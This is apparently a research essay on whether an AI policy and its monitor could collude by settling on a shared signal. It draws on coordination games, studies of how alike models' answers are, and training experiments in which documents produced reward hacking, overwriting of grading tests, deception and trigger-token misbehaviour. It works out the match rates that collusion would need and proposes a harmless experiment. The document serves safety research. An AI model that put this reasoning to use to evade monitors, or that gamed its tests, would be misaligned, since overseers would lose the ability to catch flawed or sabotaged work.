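Aharon and colleagues also tested models in the Bargaining Table game, where both players benefit from agreeing but prefer different outcomes. A blue player and an orange player each have a square on a nine-by-nine board, and disks of different values are scattered around the board. Each player separately assigns every disk to one of the two players. If they agree about a disk, the player they both named gets its value. If they disagree, each player loses 20% of the disk's value.

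Five disks can be divided between two players in 32 ways, and each division is an equilibrium if both players choose it. Each player would prefer the equilibrium that gives them the most valuable disks. They could use distance to settle on one, giving each disk to whoever is closer.

The researchers had GPT-oss play against the recorded choices of university students from an earlier study. The players' combined payoff was about 51 when both were students and about 61 when GPT-oss replaced one student. It was 26 to 30 when a program that claimed every disk for itself replaced one student. A program that followed the distance rule did better than GPT-oss, with combined payoffs of about 66 in one seat and 76 in the other.

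The larger GPT-oss model was a much better partner than the smaller one. Both models earned about 28.5, but the students earned about 32 with the larger model and 19 with the smaller. The larger model earned slightly less, about 27, when it was told to maximise its own payoff. Longer reasoning again made little difference.

These results are more encouraging for colluders than the human experiment with two skyscrapers, where a one-dollar difference spoiled most of the coordination. The Bargaining Table game gave players more to disagree about, but the larger model still disputed few disks. This may be because the board suggests a division that gives both players something. Players also lose by disputing, so giving way leaves a player no worse off than a dispute would. But a student made the other choice in every game. Two instances with partly different interests might both follow an obvious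 rule, or they might each give way and fail to coordinate, as people did with the skyscrapers.

### What harmless games leave out

Even the open questions in these experiments specify what kind of answer to give, such as a colour. A policy and a monitor would have no such instruction. They would have to settle on the same kind of signal, the same signal of that kind, and the same meaning for it. If these choices were independent and models matched on each as often as they did in Ballestero's experiment, two copies of one model would match on all three only about 37% of the time, and two different models only about 15% of the time. A published scheme could settle all three at once, which is probably the best reason to think that it would help, but none of these experiments gave models a choice between published schemes.

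Both players in the games also get the same question in nearly the same words, and are told that they have a partner who is trying to match their answer. A policy writing code and a monitor reviewing it have different instructions and see different material. Without being told, each would have to recognise that there is something to coordinate on. Each would also have to guess whether the other would collude, because a partner that wouldn't might report the signal.

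Mistakes in these games have almost no consequences, and a model has no reason to refuse to name a flower. If a colluding model would lose as much from discovery as it would gain from success, it needs a better than even chance of a match for collusion to be worthwhile. Two different models matched 53% of the time, just above that threshold, when they only had to name the same flower, city or number.

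## Where would the common ground come from: shared text, shared weights or training pressure?

If two copies of a model both answer "rose", they may agree because they learned from the same text, have the same weights, or received the same prompt. The copies in the games shared all three, so their match rates can't show which one mattered. A policy and a monitor may share only one or two, and a published signalling scheme would help some pairs more than others.

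Two instances could come to favour the same signal in four ways:

- *The same training text.* The worry about published schemes depends on this source, which even models from different companies largely share.
- *The same weights.* Copies of one model share all its habits, including habits that no text describes.
- *The same context.* The monitor always reads the policy's output, and often the task description as well. Anything both instances read could suggest the same signal to both, though developers can read it too.
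- *Training together.* If training rewards two models for understanding each other, they may develop a code of their own.

Pressure on a single model is not a fifth source, because it changes only one of the two instances.

### An example with 1,000 signals

Suppose a policy and a monitor each choose one of 1,000 possible signals, where a signal is a feature of a text together with its meaning. The percentages here are invented, since nobody has measured how strongly a real model favours any particular signal.

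| What the instances have in common | How they choose | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Each is equally likely to choose any signal | 0.1% |
| Text describing one well-known convention | Each chooses the convention 20% of the time | About 4% |
| Weights, with a quirk that no text mentions | Each follows the quirk 60% of the time | About 36% |
| Nothing, but training has given the policy a private code | The policy always uses its code, and the monitor is equally likely to choose any signal | 0.1% |

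The chance of a match is the probability that the policy chooses a given signal times the probability that the monitor chooses it, summed over all 1,000 signals. If the monitor is equally likely to choose each signal, this sum is 1 in 1,000 whatever the policy does, so training can make the policy use its code every time without making a match more likely.

If both instances have the same probability of choosing a particular signal, their match rate is roughly the square of that probability, so a quirk three times as strong as the convention produces nine times as many matches. To match half the time, each instance would have to choose the same signal about 71% of the time. A convention that each chooses 20% of the time is much better than chance, but it would still fail 24 times in 25.

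Two copies of one model have also read the same text, so they may share knowledge of the convention as well as the quirk. Suppose each copy picks the conventional signal 20% of the time. If those choices would otherwise have been scattered among the other signals, the match rate rises from 36% to about 40%. If they would otherwise have followed the quirk, the match rate falls to about 20%, because the copies now divide their choices between two popular options. Published text therefore helps most when two instances share no stronger habit, and it can make coordination worse when they do.

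### When pressure on one model reaches the other

The last row of the table assumes that the monitor has different weights from the policy and has learned nothing about the policy's code. A copy of the trained policy has the same code and might match almost every time, while a copy from before the training doesn't have the code. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to monitor Claude Mythos Preview, so a habit that began in the newer model's training would probably be missing from its monitor. The two models could still share a habit that both acquired from earlier Claude models.

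Training pressure can also interact with published text. Suppose the monitor chooses a known convention 20% of the time, and training leads the policy to use that convention every time. The two then match 20% of the time, compared with 4% when both knew the convention but neither had come under pressure. If training leads the policy to a private code instead, the match rate falls to about 0.08%, slightly worse than chance. Pressure on one model could therefore make a published scheme more useful or almost useless, depending on what the training rewards.

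If the monitor's verdicts affect the policy's reward, training will push the policy towards whatever the monitor already tends to let through. The two come to fit each other because the policy adapts, even though the monitor's weights never change. This can happen without either model being exposed to text about a signalling scheme.

A habit might also pass from one model to another through training data. In subliminal learning, a "student" model trains on text written by a "teacher" model and picks up a trait that the text doesn't mention. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, gave small teacher models a preference for an animal, then trained students on lists of numbers the teachers wrote. When teacher and student started as the same model, 97% of the students in one model family had a stronger preference for the animal after training than any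 student in the comparison group. Among those students, the preference typically rose by 35 percentage points.

The effect was much weaker when teacher and student began with different random weights and read their original training text in a different order. Only 19% of those students beat the whole comparison group, typically by less than one percentage point. Some preference still passed between models with different architectures, although earlier experiments had suggested it might not. If signalling habits spread the same way, a monitor trained on the policy's output could pick up a private code, most easily if the two began as the same model. But a preference for an animal is much simpler than a code, and most of these models had only 160 million parameters, far fewer than the models companies use as monitors.

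The argument about pressure also assumes that the monitor can't work out the policy's code from the text in front of it. A capable model might work out a simple code, but the developers' other monitors might then work it out too, which makes such a code unsafe for colluders.

### Codes that agents learn together

Researchers in emergent communication train agents on tasks that require them to exchange information, and leave the agents to invent the messages. The agents often develop a code that works well between them but fails with other agents. Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, explain that the link between message and meaning is usually arbitrary, so other agents have no way to guess it. *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (2020) compared pairs of agents that had trained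 separately and found that the senders had learned very different codes, and that agents communicated much less successfully with unfamiliar partners.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem to a game much like the one with 1,000 signals. Two players each choose one of ten levers and score a point if they choose the same one. The levers have no names, so strangers can only choose at random and will match one time in ten. The researchers then lowered the score for one lever to 0.9 points. Agents that trained together settled on one of the other nine levers and scored a full point every time, but they failed with partners from other training runs, which had settled on different levers.

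Other arbitrary choices cause the same problem. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that learn to avoid each other by swerving. Some training runs produce robots that swerve left and others produce robots that swerve right, so robots from separate runs crash half the time. According to *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), arbitrary conventions of this kind are a common result of training agents together. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) notes that the codes such agents develop suit a particular task, which limits their use elsewhere.

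These results support the claim that a model's private code does not help it coordinate with a model it was not trained with. They also show that two models trained together can develop a convention without published text. If a developer trained a policy and its monitor together and rewarded their joint success, keeping signalling schemes out of the training data would not prevent them from developing such a convention.

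Separately trained agents can still match if the problem itself has one option that stands out. Hu and colleagues trained a second set of agents with a method called other-play. Each agent practised with a partner for whom the levers had been randomly relabelled, so neither could rely on a favourite among the nine identical levers. These agents learned to choose the 0.9-point lever, the only one of its kind. It was worth a tenth of a point less than the others, but a guess among the nine would fail eight times in nine. The agents matched with strangers as well as with their training partners.

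Something similar may happen when some messages take more effort to send than others. Bullard and colleagues found that if some meanings also come up more often, there can be a single best code that separately trained agents both discover. The earlier *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* found that penalising energy use only slightly helped agents that had not trained together. Two companies that put similar pressure on their models might therefore give them the same signalling habit without sharing anything, but only if the pressure strongly favours one code over the rest.

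Most of these agents learned their codes from scratch, which limits the comparison with language models. Hu and colleagues point out that people find focal points in the names of options, which have meaning because people share a background, but the levers have no names. Language models learn many names before any developer puts pressure on them. Their private codes may therefore be less arbitrary and easier for a stranger to guess. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning within a single language model can drift towards a private code under pressure. Neither this evidence nor the emergent communication experiments can settle whether two separately trained language models would drift towards the same code.

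### How similar are models from different developers?

If training text gives models common ground, unrelated models should give similar answers even when nobody asks them to match. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how close the lists were. Different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, where identical answers would score 1. Answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2.

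That comparison makes the models look more alike than they are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two sensible answers to the same request will have a lot in common. Pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, so many of the similarities that had seemed striking were close to what two different ideas would produce. But part of the effect remained, since answers to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

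Counting particular answers avoids the problem of measuring similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. They also ran a small trial with people, but suspected that language models had written most of those answers, so they can't rule out that the 15 models were only repeating a favourite human comparison. This would still be common ground, since two instances can share a preference even if it isn't original.

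Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models from more than twenty developers to name one item from each of 95 categories, such as trees and tools, and asked each question eight times. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, and hammer 95% of the answers for tools. In the typical category, the most common answer made up 58% of all answers. For 20 categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with lists that American students had written around 2004. The top answer accounted for 69% of the models' answers on average and 36% of the students' first answers. The comparison is approximate because the students had listed as many items as they could.

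Parikh also told the models to pick a word, without naming a category. This is closer to the colluders' problem, because almost any answer would do. "Serendipity" made up 46% of the answers. At that rate, two answers drawn at random from the whole pool would both be "serendipity" about 21% of the time. That is more than in the invented example with a known convention and less than in the one with a shared quirk. The models were not trying to match anyone. However, they all received the same question, and a favourite word has no hidden meaning for a monitor to act on.

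When models avoided the most common answer, they usually chose the same alternative. Mustard made up 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup, and Tesla 95% of the inventor answers other than Edison. Two instances that both avoided the most obvious option might therefore still choose the same answer, provided each predicted that the other would avoid it too.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On one set of questions, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. On another set, which 349 models had answered, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. A shared developer raised agreement on this second set by about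 7 percentage points, and a shared architecture by about 8. More accurate models agreed more often even when they came from different developers.

A monitor from another company may therefore be less independent than it seems. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Shared mistakes are not collusion, and they may partly reflect questions with one especially plausible wrong answer. But a monitor that overlooks the same things as the policy could let a flaw pass without any signal between the two.

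Models can express similar ideas in different words. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) scored models on a scale where a high score means that answers from two different models are about as close as two answers from the same model. The score was 0.905 for meaning but only 0.341 and 0.505 on two measures of shared wording. Models also differed considerably in how they used formatting for emphasis. Two models may therefore have less common ground about how to write something than about what to say. Using a different measure, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that explanations of statistics problems were only slightly closer in wording when the models came from the same company (0.509) than when they came from different companies (0.481). Different models from one company do not have the same weights, so this result is little evidence about copies of a single model.

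### Shared text, distillation or similar fine-tuning?

Models may give similar answers for reasons other than shared text. Companies use similar architectures and training methods, and some train their models on other models' output, which is called distillation when the aim is to pass on a model's abilities. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists overlapping web data, similar architectures and similar fine-tuning among the likely causes. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or contamination with text written by models, but say they can't determine the cause because companies keep their training details secret.

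Some developers publish their models at several stages of training, so researchers can see when the similarity appears. A model first learns to continue text from a very large collection (pretraining), then learns from examples of requests and good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Developers often then train the model further on preferences or rewards.

Parikh found that supervised fine-tuning made the largest difference. One open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, gave the most common answer 23% of the time after pretraining, 54% after supervised fine-tuning and 57% after the later stages. Some of the increase came from learning to answer questions at all, so Parikh also examined the probabilities the models gave to about six popular answers in each category. After pretraining alone, each model ranked the most common answer first in 56% to 68% of the categories, compared with 17% by chance.

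Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, reached a similar conclusion by changing the fine-tuning data. They gave a pretrained Llama model 950 general examples and 30 examples of metaphors, none of them about the test topics. The model still developed a clear favourite metaphor for four of the five topics. When they added one example of an existing favourite, its share rose to between 48% and 92% of answers. A single example comparing time to a sandwich had no such effect, and implausible comparisons like this took hold only after five to seven repetitions. In these experiments, fine-tuning mostly strengthened preferences the model already had.

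Pretraining doesn't always give different models the same favourite answer. Fortier and colleagues asked three pretrained models for metaphors and began each answer for them in the style of a helpful assistant. Llama compared time to a river 87% of the time, while OLMo and Qwen compared it to a thief 85% and 76% of the time. At those rates, two copies of Llama would match at least 76% of the time and OLMo and Qwen at least 65%, but Llama and OLMo would match at most 24%. So models trained on many of the same texts can match almost as often as copies of one model, or much less often.

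Frequency in text doesn't explain the favourites well either. *A notion of prominence for games* proposed using word frequency to estimate how strongly an option stands out. In Parikh's census, the most common answer was also the most frequent word in ordinary text for only 14 of the 96 questions. "Potato" is a more frequent word than "carrot", but models named potato only four times in 828 answers. If models had chosen among the answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answer would have had an average share of about 12%, but its actual average was 63%. By analogy, counting mentions of each signalling scheme may be a poor way to predict which one models would choose.

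The word "serendipity" may have spread through fine-tuning data. OLMo 3.1 32B never gave it in 199 attempts after pretraining, but gave it 14% of the time after supervised fine-tuning. Only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples contained it. Some of those involved an imaginary tool that returned random words, most often "serendipity". This fits the idea that favourites pass into new models through artificial training data, though Parikh treats the connection as a correlation. Later training reduced the word to 2% of this model's answers, so a preference from one stage of training may not survive the next.

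Further training can also make closely related models answer differently. Two DeepSeek models with the same pretraining had different favourites in 40 of Parikh's 96 categories. A company that monitors a model with its predecessor may therefore find that the two have less in common than their history suggests. Still, for 56 of 93 models, the model with the most similar unusual answers was a relative, compared with about 43 expected by chance. This is some evidence that families share habits beyond the general favourites, but no individual pair stood out clearly among the 5,460 that Parikh tested.

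A model's tendency to cooperate may have a different origin from its favourite answers. In Affonso's games, the company that made a model was the best predictor of how cooperative it was, while coordination scores were similar across models. Affonso attributes the similarity to what all models learn in pretraining, and the differences in cooperation to what each company does afterwards. The experiments didn't test this explanation. If it is right, shared text could give models from different companies a common signal, while later training made only some of them likely to use it.

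The evidence so far suggests that pretraining gives models many preferences in common, fine-tuning makes those preferences much stronger, and training on model output may spread some of them further. This supports one part of the central claim, that unrelated models can have common ground without having trained together. It is weaker evidence that publishing a particular scheme would create that common ground, because models agree strongly on some things people rarely write about and disagree on others they must have read about many times.

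### Different prompts and roles

All these comparisons gave every model the same request, but a policy and its monitor would receive different ones. Even small differences in wording can change which option stands out. When Parikh asked for a gemstone, models divided their answers among diamond, sapphire, ruby and emerald, and two models would match about 23% of the time. When asked for "a precious stone", they said diamond 88% of the time, so two models would match at least 77% of the time. If each model received a different one of these wordings, they would match only 26% to 30% of the time.

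A change of role can have a similar effect. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for metaphors, either plainly or with an instruction to be a poet known for unexpected imagery or to avoid what most language models would say. The most common idea fell from 48% of classifiable answers with the plain request to about 35% with the added instructions. Asking for something unusual doesn't make models unpredictable, though. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. Two models with the same unusual instruction could still match often, but either would rarely match a model asked simply for a fruit, since most would answer apple.

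Settings also affect which answers a model gives. Parikh's census compared 25 models with reasoning switched on and off, and 22 gave more conventional answers with it on. Ballestero and colleagues had found that models with reasoning agreed less than models without it when they had no reason to match. Parikh's result is better evidence about what reasoning does, because it compares each model with itself, while the earlier study compared different models. A policy that reasons at length and a monitor set to answer quickly may favour different answers even if they have identical weights.

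In the example with 1,000 signals, if the monitor's instructions reduce its chance of following the shared quirk from 60% to 20%, the match rate falls from 36% to about 12%. If the instructions give the monitor a different favourite, copies with identical weights could match less often than two instances choosing at random. Shared weights are therefore most useful to colluders when the quirk appears across many kinds of prompt.

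Different prompts also weaken the advantage of shared text, since a model may think of a known convention in one role and not in the other. But a published scheme may survive the difference in prompts better than a quirk would, because its description covers what both the writer and the reader do, like the lantern plan in Lewis's example. A quirk only makes an instance likely to write something, so two copies could share a strong habit of using the same odd phrase and still have no shared idea of what the monitor should do on seeing it.

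## Does reading about a convention make a model use it?

A model can learn a signalling scheme and never use it. For a published scheme to help two instances coordinate, each must normally have learned the scheme, predict that the other will choose it, and act on that prediction.

If any one step is unlikely, two models are unlikely to both use a published scheme. As an invented example, suppose two models from different companies each recall the scheme 90% of the time. When a model recalls it, half the time it expects the other to choose it, and it acts on that expectation 40% of the time. Each model would then use the scheme 18% of the time, and if their choices are independent, both would use it about 3% of the time.

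The closest experiments changed what a model read in training and then measured its behaviour. They are good evidence on whether text can lead a model from the first step to the third, but they provide very little evidence about the second.

### Text about AI systems changes how models behave

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer and better material in a second stage called midtraining.

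The first model was trained on unfiltered text. For the second, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, which was 9.3% of the data in the first stage and 7.9% in the second. They replaced it with repeats of other documents. The last two models were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a high-stakes choice. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

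The researchers then asked each model 4,174 questions. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning that it serves the AI's own ends (such as avoiding shutdown) against its developers' wishes. The researchers drew 2,671 questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and wrote an average of about 2,800 documents of each kind for each one. The other 1,503 came from a textbook. They wrote no documents for those, to test whether the effect would spread to questions the documents didn't cover.

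The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action. It includes two more models that were given the documents about badly behaved AIs only late in training.

| What the model read about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AIs, throughout training | 9% | 6% |
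| Added documents about badly behaved AIs, throughout training | 51% | 40% |
| The same, in midtraining only | 67% | 60% |
| The same, in an extra stage at the very end | 74% | 68% |

Documents about badly behaved AIs had only a small effect when the model read them throughout training, and the effect did not carry over to the textbook questions. The model chose the misaligned action 51% of the time, up from 45%, but this might only mean that its choices had become closer to random, which would give 50%. Documents read late in training had a much larger effect, which did carry over, although there were only about a tenth as many of them. The timing of documents may therefore matter more than their number. Developers decide the order of the training data, so a scheme's publication date is a poor guide to when in training a model will encounter it.

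Text may also have more effect when it closely resembles the test. Tice and colleagues found that fiction about admirable AI characters had far less effect than the documents about specific dilemmas, and they suspect this is mainly because those documents were so similar to the test questions. If so, a technical account of how one model could signal to another would probably have more effect than a novel that mentions such a signal in passing.

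The researchers did only one training run of each kind because each run took about 20,000 hours of chip time. Their error bars come from asking the questions in eight formats, so they don't measure how much a second run would have differed.

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a 2025 research note from Anthropic by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reported a similar effect in models that had already finished pretraining. (Nathan Hu, who led this work, is not the Hu of the lever game.) Reward hacking means getting a high reward in ways that defeat the purpose of the task. The researchers trained the models further on synthetic documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. One set, of 150 million tokens, described Claude as a model that always reward hacks when it gets the chance, and the other, of 92 million tokens, described it as a model that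 never does.

The largest model in the company's test series reward hacked in 4.7% of its responses before this training. Training on the first set of documents raised the rate to 9.1%, and training on the second set instead lowered it to 3.5%. For Haiku, a small Claude model, the rate went from 4.1% to 7.2% with the first set or to 2.9% with the second. One model in the series did not reward hack more after the first set, and the researchers could not explain why. The smallest did not reward hack less after the second, perhaps because it often failed to stay on task.

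Reading about a behaviour also made the models think about it more, even when the documents denied that Claude behaved that way. In the largest model, reasoning about how to get reward rose from 0.5% of responses to 7.3% after the documents that called Claude a reward hacker, and to 2.2% after the documents that denied it. The smaller rise apparently occurred because some of the denying documents argued that serving the user is the best way to earn reward. By analogy, an article that condemns a signalling scheme might still make a model think of the scheme, though in this experiment the denying documents made the model reward hack less.

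These results may not apply directly to published schemes, for two reasons. First, the documents told the model how Claude behaves, whereas a paper about a signalling scheme usually describes something a model could do. Lewis would call the paper's description a proposal, and a model may have less reason to follow it. Second, the experiment used a large amount of text. Most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens, equivalent to about 100,000 documents of 600 tokens each, all read together at the end of pretraining. Soon afterwards, the Effective Altruism Forum post *consider keeping your threat models private* argued that the result has implications for public discussion of AI risks. The forum's summary of the post noted that nobody knows how much text it would take outside the laboratory.

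### What later training removes

The later stages of training, which researchers together call post-training, might remove whatever a model picked up from its reading.

Tice and colleagues gave their four main models the same post-training, first on 2.15 million conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They then asked the article questions again, with a prompt telling the model to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model whose earlier training included text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text.

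The documents about badly behaved AIs had more confusing effects. The model given them throughout training ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a bad behaviour may make it easier to target in post-training. But some of the models given such documents late in training stayed more misaligned after post-training.

The safety examples in this post-training mostly covered dangerous requests and toxic language, and hardly any covered the dilemmas in the test. An unfamiliar signalling convention would probably get even less coverage, since developers rarely write training examples against a habit they haven't noticed.

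Post-training removed more of the effect in the Anthropic experiments. After light training that rewarded only answer format, Haiku models that had read the first set of documents tried to overwrite the tests that graded their code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for models that had read neither set. More realistic post-training reduced these attempts to about zero. It also removed the increase in deception, except under one reward scheme, where deceptive reasoning stayed at 1.5% instead of 0.1%. Small increases in ordinary reward hacking remained after every kind of post-training, though some may have been due to chance.

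Training a model on supplied answers removed more of the influence of its earlier reading than training it on rewards did. Hu and colleagues think this is because a model trained on rewards learns from answers it wrote itself, which that reading has already influenced.

A tendency can also return after it seems to have gone. In a further experiment, all the models reasoned very little about reward after post-training. The researchers then put them in a simple environment that accepted reward hacks as correct. All the models hacked more, but those that had read the first set of documents reasoned about reward far more often than the others. Published text and training pressure may therefore work together, with the text making an option familiar and the reward encouraging the model to use it.

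### Tying a behaviour to a marker

For a model to use a signalling convention, a particular marker has to trigger a particular response, and other text should not trigger it. The closest experiment, reported in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026), had a defensive purpose. A model sometimes learns something useful and something harmful from the same training data. The researchers wanted the model to associate the harmful part with a special mode that users would never enter.

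They worked with Nemotron 3 Super, an open model from Nvidia with 120 billion parameters, and added a new token to its vocabulary to stand for the mode. The main experiment had four stages:

1. The model read 300 million tokens of synthetic documents about AIs that behave badly when the token is in their prompt and normally otherwise. The researchers mixed these with an equal amount of ordinary text.
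2. It trained on 200,000 ordinary conversations, none of which mentioned the token.
3. It trained on 18,447 conversations in which an assistant gives dangerous advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, each with the token in the prompt.
4. The researchers tested it on new questions, without the token.

At the end the model gave risky advice 21% of the time. A comparison model that went through stages 2 and 3 with the same prompts, but had never read the documents, did so 49% of the time. On broader tests of misbehaviour the rates were 17% and 41%. When the researchers put the token back in the prompt, the two models misbehaved about equally.

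This is the closest evidence that text can tie a marker to a behaviour. The token got its meaning only from the documents, not from the ordinary conversations, and the documents changed what the model learned from the dangerous advice.

The documents were not the only cause of the misbehaviour, however. In stage 3 the model saw the token and the bad behaviour together thousands of times, which might be enough to connect the two. To test this, the researchers wrote other sets of documents. In one the token makes an AI relate everything to baking, in another to the Golden Gate Bridge, and in a third it changes nothing. With the token in the prompt, models that had read these harmless documents misbehaved about as much as those that had read about misbehaviour. O'Brien and colleagues take this to mean that stage 3, not the topic of the documents, tied the bad behaviour to the token.

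The documents' topic mattered more when the token was absent. Documents about misbehaviour then reduced risky advice by an average of about 32 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the harmless documents. On the broader tests, the reductions were closer, at 20 and 13 points. So the model mainly learned from the documents not to misbehave when the token was absent.

A second set of experiments gives better evidence of what text does alone. In these, the researchers rewarded the models for giving bad advice instead of showing them examples of it. When the researchers put the token in the prompt and asked the models about their goals, some that had read the baking documents included baking in harmful plans, and some that had read the bridge documents talked about the bridge. The rewards had nothing to do with baking or bridges, so the models must have got that connection from the documents.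 The researchers give a few excerpts as examples but do not say how often this happened.

The documents alone were still a weak trigger. Early in this training, models with the token in their prompt were slower to try giving risky advice than models whose prompt told them to.

Several other results bear on how a published convention might take hold:

- *Examples worked better than descriptions.* Documents that showed the behaviour had more effect than documents that only described it, though both had some. A paper with worked examples might therefore teach a model more than an abstract proposal.
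- *More text did not always help.* Ten million tokens of documents had little effect. The effect was strongest at 300 million tokens and weaker at 1.8 billion, perhaps because the model by then remembered the bad behaviour better than the condition attached to it.
- *The result depended on the model and on luck.* The same recipe failed with a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family and had mixed success with one of 550 billion. In the reward experiments, repeated runs often differed widely. Two models that read the same text could end up with different habits.
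- *The marker was imprecise.* The ordinary word "quarantine" in the prompt, which is related to the token's name, raised risky advice from 21% to 51%. "Simulation" raised it to 43% and "sandbox" to 38%. None of these words had any such effect before stage 3. A monitor with a similarly loose association would react to innocent text.

Collusion requires the policy to choose a marker without anyone suggesting one, and the monitor to respond to it. Even a strong and precise link would cover only something like the monitor's role, because the researchers always put the token in the prompt themselves and deliberately kept the model from learning to write it.

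There is a little evidence about how models name the mode themselves. Since they could not write the token, they invented substitutes, and one called it "elcome mode". When researchers asked them for an English synonym, "quarantine" was among the three most common answers, although the documents never used it as an ordinary word. Models that have read the same documents may therefore agree on a name when someone asks for one. But these models also started from the same weights, and they did not settle on a single name without such a request.

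A new token would also be useless as a convention between different companies' models, because other models don't have it in their vocabulary. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) leaves all of a model's existing weights unchanged and trains only the numbers that represent the new word, using examples of the answers it should produce. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) does much the same with questions and answers about a trait. In both cases the meaning is stored in numbers that no other model has, so a published scheme has to work through words that unrelated models already know.

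Tice and colleagues had also used a special token, but to encourage good behaviour. They wrote nearly 29,000 stories in which the token names a very virtuous character, then told the model that it was this character. The model chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on ordinary web text. But its training data also lacked most discussion of AI, which lowers the rate by itself, so it is hard to tell how much the stories contributed.

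### Why one model's conduct is not agreement

These studies all measure how one model behaves, not whether two instances make the same choice. How often one model picks an action doesn't show how often two instances would agree. In the experiment with two-option questions, a model that always answers a given question the same way will match its own copy every time, whether it picks the misaligned action for 9% of the questions or 74%. Two different models that each pick it for half the questions might agree on all of them or none.

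The studies also didn't measure what a model expects another model to do. A model may make a habit of a behaviour it has read about, without considering a partner. Two instances with the same habit would match without forming any expectations about each other. But they would also follow the habit when there was nobody to match, which would give developers more chances to notice it.

### A harmless test of all three steps

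Researchers could test the whole chain with an invented convention that has no use outside the experiment. Suppose a fictional town has twelve tiles with made-up names, one of them "velm", and people there sometimes have to choose the same tile as a stranger without talking. Researchers would train copies of one base model, each on a different set of documents with the same total amount of text.

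| What the documents contain | What the model's choices would show |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text, with no tiles | How models choose among unfamiliar names |
| All twelve tiles, equally often, with no custom | The effect of knowing the names |
| "Velm" far more often than the rest, with no custom | Whether being well known is enough |
| Townspeople who choose "velm" to match strangers | Whether a convention in use adds anything |
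| A writer who proposes "velm" for this purpose, with no sign that anyone does it | Whether a mere proposal works as well |

The last set most resembles a research paper. The favoured tile should vary at random between training runs, so that nobody credits a convention for choices caused by an attractive name.

After the same short post-training, every model would play the picking, guessing and matching games from the Amsterdam and Nottingham experiments, with the tiles as options. The researchers would shuffle the list each time and not mention the town. After the games, they would ask each model, in a fresh context, what the townspeople do. That question tests whether the model can recall the convention, the guessing game tests whether it predicts that others will follow it, and the matching game tests whether it acts on that prediction.

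With twelve tiles, random choice produces a match 8.3% of the time, which is a normalised coordination index of 1. If the documents lead a model to choose "velm" 40% of the time and spread its other choices evenly, its copies will match about 19% of the time, for an index of 2.3. The same index could arise if the documents only made the model prefer "velm", in which case it would choose that tile just as often when not asked to match. Stronger evidence that the model uses "velm" as a convention would be that it chooses the tile more often in the matching game than in the picking game, and that this increase is larger in models that had read about the custom than in models that had only read the name often.

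In a separate round, the researchers could tell the model that its partner has never heard of the town. A model that takes its partner's knowledge into account should then stop relying on "velm", while one that chooses it out of habit would keep doing so.

Copies of one model could choose the same signal because they share weights, so the researchers should also pair models from separate training runs and from different families. They should also pair a model that has read about the convention with one that has not. If coordination depends on shared text, these mixed pairs should choose the same signal much less often than pairs in which both models have read about the convention.

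*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) offers a template for varying the amount of text. It trained three base models (two sizes of Gemma 3, and GLM-4.5-Air) on between one million and one billion tokens of synthetic documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. The low end of that range is the most relevant to published conventions, but even one million tokens may be too many. Three hundred documents would be a lot of attention for most papers, yet at 600 tokens each they total only 180,000 tokens.

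As the runs on Nemotron show, each combination would need several training runs with different random seeds (starting values that determine, for example, the order in which a model reads its documents). Ten thousand games with one trained model measure that model's habits very precisely, but they count as a single result about the documents' effect.

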